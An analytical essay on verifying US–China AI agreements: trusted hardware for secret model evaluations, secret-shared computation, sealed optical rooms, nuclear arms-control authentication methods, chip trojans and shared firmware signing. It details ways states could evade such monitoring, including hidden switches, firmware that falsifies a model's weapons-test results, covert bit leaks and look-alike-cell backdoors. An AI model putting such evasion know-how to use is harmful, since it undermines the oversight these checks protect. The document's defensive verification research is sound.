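A vendor from a third country would help if neither China nor the United States could influence it. China would then have less reason to fear a false pass, and the American developer would have less reason to fear a leak. But both protections would depend on the same vendor, so either side could undermine the arrangement by secretly influencing that vendor.

A vendor based in a third country may still be under one side's control. The CIA, for example, secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG. A chip company might also depend on American design software, Chinese customers or a factory that one side can pressure, and its own government might want a copy of the model or the evaluation questions. Both sides would therefore have to examine the company's owners, suppliers, staff and sales, and agree on what they found.

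Speed would matter less than it does for commercial AI, because a test is a small job and can run slowly. The vendor would still need enough chips with enough memory to hold a frontier model, which excludes many companies that could make a simple security device.

### Why two vendors protect results but endanger secrets

Instead of looking for one vendor that both sides trust, they could run the test on chips from two vendors and accept a result only if both machines agree. Let *p* be the probability that someone who wants to cheat can subvert one vendor's chip, and *q* the probability for the other's. If these are independent, a false result gets through only when both chips are subverted, with probability

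*pq*

Secrecy works the other way. If both machines hold the whole model, the weights are safe only when both chips are sound, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The probability of a leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If both *p* and *q* are 5%, adding the second vendor cuts the risk of a false result from 5% to 0.25% but raises the risk of a leak from 5% to 9.75%. Schnabl and colleagues describe the same trade-off without the formula. They suggest running their protocol on several vendors' hardware so people can choose which attestation to trust, but warn that a single compromised machine could leak the model and the test.

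In a treaty, the chance that a chip is subverted depends on which government is trying to cheat. Suppose each government has a 50% chance of subverting a chip from its own vendor, a 2% chance with its rival's, and a 10% chance with a third country's (these numbers are invented). The model being tested is American, so the United States would want to learn the test questions and get a false pass, and China would want the model's weights.

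| Arrangement | False pass | Weights leak to China | Questions leak to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA only | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Huawei only | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Third-country vendor only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA and Huawei, each with all the secrets | 1% | 51% | 51% |
| NVIDIA and Huawei, with the secrets split | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Running the whole test on both chips gives China a result it can believe, but exposes each side's secrets to the other side's chip. It also makes the test easier to sabotage, because either government could have its vendor's chip give a wrong answer, and the disagreement would prevent a pass without showing who was to blame.

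The last row of the table requires a way for two machines to use a model that neither can read. The developer could generate a set of random numbers *R*, one for each weight in *W*, then send *R* to one machine and *W* − *R* to the other. If the subtraction wraps around at a fixed maximum, as on a clock, each machine's share looks like random noise, and recovering the weights requires both shares. The inspectors could split their questions in the same way.

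The machines then have to calculate with the shares. Addition is easy because each machine can add its own shares, but multiplication is harder. If the weights are *W*₁ + *W*₂ and the input is *x*₁ + *x*₂, with one share of each on each machine, their product is

*W*₁*x*₁ + *W*₁*x*₂ + *W*₂*x*₁ + *W*₂*x*₂

Each machine can calculate one of these four terms alone. The two middle terms combine numbers from different machines, so the machines have to exchange disguised messages to calculate them. A language model multiplies secret numbers in every layer, and some of its other operations are even harder to split. The test would therefore run much more slowly than on one machine.

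Even when the secrets are split, one dishonest machine could falsify the result by changing its share of the answer. The two sides would also need mathematical check codes on the shares, which let the honest machine detect a change and stop. These codes add further overhead, but with them, a false result again requires subverting both chips.

Splitting only the decryption key would take much less computation. Neither machine alone could decrypt the stored weights, but one machine would have to combine the parts of the key to run the model in the ordinary way. A fault in that machine could expose all the weights, so key splitting protects a model in storage better than one under test.

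The numbers in the table are also correct only if the two vendors' weaknesses are unrelated. The TEE.fail attack affected products from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, so buying from different companies does not guarantee different flaws. In the example where *p* and *q* are both 5%, adding a 1% chance of a common flaw that compromises both chips raises the risk of a false result from 0.25% to about 1.25%. The common flaw accounts for about four-fifths of that risk. Two vendors that share a factory or use the same licensed circuit design may offer less protection than they appear to.

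### Keeping the secrets in the room

The leak formula assumes that a subverted chip can send out what it reads. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes a design intended to make this impossible. Cankaya argues that researchers should largely stop trying to make AI chips that two rival states can both trust. Instead, each state would use its own processors, and simple optical parts that both can inspect would control what leaves the room.

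The design is mainly for checking samples of a data centre's work, but the same room could run a model evaluation. The room would be inside the American facility, and its only connections to the outside would be a few monitored fibres. It would hold at least three small clusters, possibly taking up no more than three server racks in total. The United States would trust the hardware in one cluster, China the hardware in another, and a third party the hardware in a third.

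The developer would load its model onto all three clusters, and the inspectors would send their questions by fibre. Optical splitters would give each cluster the same inputs. The clusters would run the test separately and compare their verdicts, and a verdict could leave only if all three agreed. Another splitter would give both governments a copy of whatever came out.

A basic splitter is two glass fibres fused together. It has no software or circuits, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Engineers can make a link one-way by using a sender with no receiver and a receiver with no laser. The Americans could also monitor the link for light travelling in the wrong direction.

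The outgoing verdict needs more protection, because a Chinese machine could hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light. An American device would convert the light into an electrical signal and resend it as new light with different timing. The Chinese machine would get a copy of the new signal and could check that the Americans had not changed the verdict.

The Chinese machine could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others and preventing a release. Cankaya proposes that the two sides investigate if such failures exceed a set limit. Leaking a 256-bit key this way would take about 256 failed tests, so a strict limit would work well against large leaks. But Cankaya warns that even a few bits may matter in a room where the inspecting state's programmable machines handle the other side's secrets.

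This design makes Huawei chips much more acceptable to the American developer, because a hidden function in the chip might copy the weights but would have no easy way to get them out of the building. China could run the test on its own hardware and trust the result, while the United States would rely on its guards and the optical parts to protect the model.

The questions have weaker protection. An American machine would process them inside an American building, where the United States has the best opportunity to hide a transmitter or interfere with a power cable. China would need its own guards and sensors there. A safer approach would be to assume the questions might leak, have the developer commit to the model before seeing them, and use them only once.

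### Whether the two sides can do without a shared chip

In principle, Cankaya is right that the two states do not need a chip they both trust. China can believe the result because its own machine calculated it, and the United States can believe its secrets are safe because it controls the exits. But each side still has to trust other things, including its own processors, the guards, the optical parts and the walls.

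A state can have difficulty trusting even its own processors. Cankaya treats a chip as untrusted unless the state relying on it made and assembled it at home. Many advanced American chips are made in Taiwan and would fail this test. Cankaya suggests pairing a simple, carefully built control device with a fast accelerator that nobody has to trust. The control device gives the accelerator a calculation without revealing the answer the other side claimed, then compares the two answers.

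Comparing results from the two states' clusters works less well for evaluations than for checking past work. If the American and Chinese clusters both used NVIDIA accelerators, and NVIDIA's firmware made a model perform badly on weapons questions, both clusters would produce the same false result without exchanging answers. Such firmware would be difficult to build, but China could avoid the risk by using Huawei accelerators.

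Different chips can produce slightly different answers because they round numbers in a different order. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces another machine's calculations and demonstrated it on a 4-billion-parameter model. An evaluation may not need exact agreement on every word. If each cluster reports only pass or fail, rounding would cause a disagreement mainly when the model's score is close to the limit.

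One commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that making every calculation repeatable would slow down AI work across a whole data centre. Cankaya replied that much of the common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them. This is a reason to use the design for evaluations, which mostly involve running a finished model.

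Commenters also worried about false alarms. If the system often flagged innocent work, a cheat could pass off a violation as another mistake, and inspectors might learn to ignore warnings. This is a serious objection to monitoring millions of jobs a day. False alarms are easier to resolve in a scheduled test because both sides are present and can repeat it when the machines give different results.

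Showing that the tested model is also the deployed one would require taps at the data centre to record hashes of the traffic. Computers in the room would then re-run a random sample of customers' requests with the tested weights. If the developer sent 1% of requests to a different model, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. This would cover only data centres that the inspectors knew about. Cankaya accepts a commenter's point that the agreement would also need reliable chip tracking.

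Cryptography might eventually remove the need for Chinese hardware near the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove, without revealing the model, that a committed model produced an answer. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's calculation over 2,048 words or word parts. At that speed, proving the answers to 1,000 short questions would take about nine days on one GPU, or less than a day on ten.

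Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as long for each proof. This extrapolates far beyond the models tested, but it suggests that proofs may become practical for short evaluations before they do for whole data centres. Long tests, in which the model works through a task for hours, would take far longer to prove. The developer would also see the test questions, because it creates the proofs. Current proof systems usually require the developer to reveal the model's general structure, though not its weights.

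Nobody has yet shown that the complete room would withstand a determined state. Cankaya calls the design a working draft and asks security experts to look for flaws. Cankaya and colleagues, whose gateway uses the same principle, warn that power lines and heat could carry information out of a building that one side controls. A room with three racks is easier to shield than a data centre, so an evaluation would be a sensible way to try the idea.

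If the room works, China will not need NVIDIA's attestation to believe the result. The American developer will also need the attestation less, because the model never leaves an American building. It would still help the United States check that its own rack had loaded the agreed program and that nobody had altered the software.

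## Examining hardware made by the inspected state

Rival states may not need a shared chip to run a test in a sealed room. But the inspected state's own chips run the daily workloads in its data centres, and their reports could give inspectors more detail than any outside measurement. Inspectors could rely on those reports if they could examine the chips well enough to know the reports were true. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem, with much simpler machines, since the end of the Cold War.

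### When the host supplies the equipment

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia discussed how to confirm that plutonium in sealed containers came from dismantled weapons. An ordinary radiation detector would reveal the exact mix of plutonium isotopes, which Russia keeps secret. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, explain that the host country would therefore most likely supply the equipment. The inspectors would then have to read their results from a machine supplied by the country they were inspecting.

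Arms control specialists distinguish between authentication, by which the inspectors gain confidence that the equipment reports accurately, and certification, by which the host satisfies itself that the equipment leaks no secrets. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) also counts as certification everything else the host requires before it lets the equipment run in its building. Certification in this sense is unrelated to a vendor's certificate for a key.

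An information barrier is a set of technical measures and procedures that keep a detector's data inside the machine and release only an agreed answer, such as a green light if a container holds more than two kilograms of plutonium. It makes certification easier but authentication harder, because inspectors never see the data behind the answer. A trusted execution environment that runs a secret test on an AI model and releases only "pass" or "fail" is also an information barrier, and its results are hard to authenticate for the same reason.

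Ordinary testing cannot remove that doubt. Tolk (2007) warns in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* of a "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the equipment work correctly during tests and give false results in real use. American inspectors could get correct reports from a thousand trial jobs on a Huawei chip, and the firmware might still falsify the report on any job that began with a secret code.

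A Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre is host-supplied equipment. China can certify it fairly easily because a Chinese company made it, but American inspectors would find it hard to authenticate. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* treats equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it. By that rule, an NVIDIA chip that has spent a year in a Chinese warehouse is also host-supplied, and American inspectors would have to check it for tampering even though they trusted its vendor.

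### Random choice among identical copies

Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that could satisfy both:

1. The two sides design the equipment together, and neither may add a part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
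3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. Any spares go into storage under both sides' seals.
4. The inspectors examine the copies they took home in their own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The inspectors cannot add anything to the copy that measures the host's secrets, because they never have private access to it. The host has private access to the copies only before it knows which one the inspectors will choose. If it alters every copy, the inspectors will have an altered one in their laboratory. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful authentication tool.

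The same procedure could work for a small AI test. Suppose China builds 20 identical machines for testing a Chinese model, and American inspectors choose one to use and ten others to take apart. If China alters one machine, the inspectors have a 1 in 20 chance of using it and a 1 in 2 chance of taking it apart. Altering more machines would not raise China's chance of getting an altered machine used undetected above 5%, provided the inspectors can recognise an alteration.

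After choosing a machine, the inspectors have to use seals, cameras or guards to stop the host from swapping it. They also have to choose early. Tolk notes that the laboratory examination often destroys the equipment, and that inspectors can no longer take samples once the equipment has measured a sensitive item. A Chinese developer would have the same reason to withhold a machine that had held its model.

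Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously, because a supplier cannot prepare a doctored delivery for a customer it does not recognise. American inspectors cannot choose the chips in a Chinese data centre, but they could secretly buy the same model elsewhere and compare the two. This might expose a version made specially for inspected sites, but not a hidden function that Huawei put in every chip it sold.

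MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how it works in practice is not well understood. They also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement. Inspectors of AI data centres cannot assume this, because they are mainly looking for a state that secretly wants to break the agreement.

### Two trials of nuclear equipment

VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov, built a plutonium-measuring system called AVNG. According to Smith's paper *AVNG*, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency took part in the initial design, and the United States funded the final system. The system's lights showed whether a sealed canister contained plutonium, whether it held more than two kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

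*AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the design helped observers trust the lights. When the canister held nothing secret, AVNG could run in an open mode that showed the full measurements on a screen. In secure mode, it showed only the lights. One computer took the measurements while another controlled the mode, and no data could pass from the control computer to the measuring computer. The measuring computer therefore performed the same steps in both modes, so correct results in open mode were evidence that the lights were also correct in secure mode.

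In June 2009, the Russian team demonstrated AVNG over three days, using plutonium samples of 1 to 3.5 kilograms. The team also opened a door while the system was in secure mode, cut the power and pressed the emergency stop. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues) reports that the indicator lights were correct for every sample and that the system shut down as designed in these emergency tests.

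The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area, where they watched video of the measurements each afternoon. To check that the video was new, they gave the Russians objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording. They also chose which sample the team would measure next.

The demonstration is good evidence that a host can build equipment to a joint specification and make its results easier to believe. But it did not test whether one side could find a switch that the other had hidden. The random choices concerned what to measure, and Thron and colleagues mention random selection of AVNG's own electronic parts only as a possibility.

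In a joint project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway each built a prototype device from a shared design, using standard electronic parts that were easy to inspect (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The device showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared material. Before an inspection, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then examine the one it had removed. Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise with a mock nuclear weapon that contained radioactive cobalt. However, the inspectors did not authenticate the host-supplied equipment during the exercise, and that is the step that matters most for chips made by the inspected state's own vendor.

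Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes later tests on real plutonium, after which the equipment could identify weapons-grade material in a laboratory. A 2010 exercise was less successful. The host kept so much about its building secret that the inspectors wondered whether the host could fake the radiation measurement, and they failed to develop a suitable inspection strategy. At a workshop the next year, experts from 12 other countries and the United States agreed that the technology still needed major development before all parties could have confidence in it. By 2015, the two countries had spent eight years on a battery-powered device with only one function, even though they were on friendly terms.

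### Sampling AI chips

American inspectors could treat a delivery of new Huawei chips as a large set of identical copies. They would choose some at random to take apart, and the rest would go into the data centre. The formula for random checks of traffic records applies here too, with *p* as the share of altered chips, *n* as the number examined and *d* as the probability that an examination recognises an alteration. For a large batch, the chance of finding at least one is

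1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and the examination never misses an alteration, 300 chips give the inspectors about a 95% chance. The result depends heavily on the quality of the examination:

| Share of chips altered | Alterations that the examination recognises | Chance of success with 300 chips | Chance of success with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 99% |
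| 1% | One in ten | 26% | 63% |
| 0.3% | All | 59% | 95% |
| Any | None | 0% | 0% |

At $30,000 each, 300 chips would cost $9 million, or 3% of the price of 10,000. That seems affordable for an important treaty. But the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations leaves a margin of only about 0.3% at a 10,000-chip site. Inspectors would have to destroy about a tenth of the site's chips to have a 95% chance of detecting that many altered ones.

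The inspectors should take their sample before the chips process anything secret. They would then have to protect the remaining chips for years, while technicians open servers and replace broken parts. Kouzes and Fuller say that equipment may need to be authenticated again after a repair. In a large data centre, inspectors would then have to examine repaired equipment continually.

The inspectors also need to know what an unaltered chip looks like. If they compare the sampled chips only with one another, they can find a few that differ from the rest. But if Huawei designed a hidden function into every chip, all 300 would look the same. To find that function, the inspectors would need the chip's design, which is among Huawei's most valuable secrets. NVIDIA would be just as reluctant to show its designs to Chinese inspectors.

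Sampling chips also cannot detect a false certificate for a key held outside any chip. Every chip in the data centre could be perfect while an ordinary computer elsewhere signed the reports.

### Recognising a hidden circuit

Someone could add a hidden function to a chip at the factory or in the original design. An examiner can look for changes made at the factory by grinding away the back of the chip, photographing its circuits with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. This examination destroys the chip.

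In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found that some cells with different functions look the same in these images. They studied public images of four chips made with 90- to 28-nanometre processes. For each type of cell, they combined 50 images to remove noise and recorded the positions of the vertical metal connections. Most types looked clearly different, but in the 28-nanometre chip they could not distinguish five pairs of cells with different functions. Many of the closest matches had opposite functions, such as passing on a signal and reversing it.

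Dorschel and colleagues then designed a back door for Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping just two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor give every program the highest level of access, so an ordinary program could read the chip's secret keys. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processor, but existing images of the same cells showed what an examiner would see.

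This back door is crude, because anyone who ran a program that tried to read protected memory would notice it. A version that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would require many more altered cells. More expensive imaging might also distinguish some of the matching pairs. Even so, the experiment shows that a chip can pass an imaging inspection and still contain a back door.

Designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little effect on size or speed, which is the most useful finding for a treaty. Two states that designed a chip together could therefore make it easier to examine. The implications for current AI accelerators are less clear, because these use much more advanced processes than 28 nanometres. The smallest of the four processes had the most look-alike cells, but the 40-nanometre one had the fewest close matches, so the problem does not grow steadily as circuits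 shrink.

Dorschel and colleagues assume that the original design contains no hidden functions. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) consider the possibility that it does in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*. They built a program that adds circuits resembling hidden functions to large chip designs without changing what the user sees. Leading machine-learning detectors failed to find these circuits. Public test sets for such detectors are much smaller, so good scores on them may be weak evidence of how the detectors perform on real chips. Popryho and colleagues deliberately made their examples difficult, and a team of experts with full documentation might do better than the detectors. But inspectors cannot yet rely on software to search a rival's design for hidden functions.

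Inspectors would also have to check that the finished chip matches its design. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to determine whether a scan of a chip matches the code that describes its circuits. Brotz wants researchers to measure how often inspection tools accept a faithful copy and how often they catch a changed one. He proposes that one organisation build equipment and another run blind tests on it, a contest that the nuclear trials lacked.

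*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences available from design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. It also proposes that neutral authorities carry out checks, which could let a vendor avoid showing its designs to a rival. The two states would still need to agree on an authority that neither could influence.

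### Open security chips

The two states could put a small security chip beside an AI accelerator and examine that chip instead of the whole accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design of this kind called FlexHEG. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through a security processor with a public design, which could record, encrypt or block it. A tamper-proof enclosure around both chips and the accelerator's memory would erase the secrets stored inside and permanently disable the accelerator if someone tried to open it.

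Inspectors could rely on the security processor's reports instead of the accelerator's. Experts from both countries could study the processor's design and choose cells that an examiner can tell apart. The two sides could then randomly sample the finished security chips. Because the processor is separate from the accelerator, a factory might be able to make it with an older process that is easier to inspect.

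Treaty engineers could build on security hardware designs that companies have already published. In 2019, Google and its partners launched OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project that uses the Ibex core. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside a larger chip. However, the designers of both projects had commercial customers in mind. Caliptra would also be harder to inspect because inspectors would have to find and examine it among the vendor's secret circuits.

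The strongest technical objection is complexity. In 2001, Kouzes and colleagues advised designers of nuclear equipment to consider an older, simpler processor even if it performed less well. They also warned that the cost of authentication rises faster than the confidence it provides, and that confidence never reaches 100%. A FlexHEG processor cannot be very simple, because it has to keep up with the accelerator's traffic. It would also monitor only part of what happened inside the accelerator. If the vendor had hidden a function there, the accelerator might send the FlexHEG processor false information about the accelerator's state.

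Even if a design is published, a factory could make something different. Petrie and colleagues believe that random inspections and other monitoring could secure the supply chain, but they do not work out the details. The results on look-alike cells suggest that those details will matter.

Development time may be the hardest objection to answer. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected the research and development to take several years, and were unsure how secure the result would be. They were building a prototype from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Even a finished design would not cover accelerators already in use unless engineers could retrofit it.

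Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, so negotiators do not have to wait for open security chips. Those chips would be more useful for later agreements that need precise, continuous reports from every accelerator.

### Sharing control of firmware and keys

A well-examined chip could still run dishonest firmware. Petrie and colleagues propose that the security processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. Installing bad firmware would then require *k* signatures, and blocking a good update would require control of *n* − *k* + 1 parties. If the United States and China both had to sign, neither could install firmware alone, but either could block every update. If any three of five parties had to sign, it would take three parties to install bad firmware and three to block a good update. These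 thresholds offer little protection if one government can direct several of the signers.

FlexHEG chips might stop working unless their owners installed regular updates, so a group of signers could try to force new restrictions on everyone else through those updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners should always be able to return to an approved version with only basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together.

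Petrie and colleagues propose shared signatures only for firmware. The two states could also use them for the certificates on chips' keys, but this would be harder. Every signer can read the firmware's source code and compile it before signing. Signing a certificate means vouching that a particular key is inside a particular chip, which nobody can confirm by looking at a file.

American and Chinese officials would therefore need to be present when each chip generated its key. They would record the public half of the key with the chip's serial number, and both governments would sign the certificate. American inspectors would accept only reports signed with these keys. If Huawei later certified a key on an ordinary computer, the certificate would lack the American signature.

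Joint certification would remove the easiest way for a vendor to help its state cheat. But a dishonest designer could make the chips generate keys that Huawei could predict and copy to other computers. Someone might also extract a key from a registered chip later. Joint certification therefore works best with an open design, random sampling and protection against physical attack.

Shared control also lets each state obstruct the other. For example, the United States could delay a new Chinese data centre by refusing to certify its chips. The agreement would need a deadline for objections and perhaps a third party to settle disputes.

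### Tasks that inspection could open to own-vendor hardware

These measures would help with different tasks, and some would be useful only in combination.

| Measure | Task it could open to own-vendor hardware | What the inspectors would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design, with random choice among duplicates | Measuring power or recording network traffic with devices that the inspected state built | Their own examination and the seals |
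| The same procedure for complete test machines | Testing the inspected state's model | The accelerator's design and any secret code |
| Random sampling of new AI chips | None alone, but it would support reports on declared work | The design, firmware and keys |
| Joint control of firmware and key certificates | None alone, but it would tie each report to a known chip and approved firmware | The chip's design and physical security |
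| Open security chips with sampling and joint control | Confirming declared work and accounting for all use of a known data centre | The enclosure and whatever the security chip cannot see |

Power meters and network recorders are the best place to start, because they are most like the nuclear equipment. They can be simple, and the two sides can build spare copies to take apart. If the procedure worked, inspectors would not have to bring all their own instruments into the inspected state's data centres.

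Model tests could come next. A test needs only a few machines, so inspectors could take apart a large share of the duplicates. But the machines would still contain complex accelerators, and a flaw in every copy could falsify the result or reveal the inspectors' questions. Until examiners can find such flaws, the inspecting state should also run the test on its own hardware.

Accounting for a whole data centre is much harder, because the state could use even a small share of unexamined chips to break a strict rule. Nearly every accelerator would need a trustworthy security chip, a registered key and protection from tampering for as long as it was in use. These measures would not help inspectors find a hidden site.
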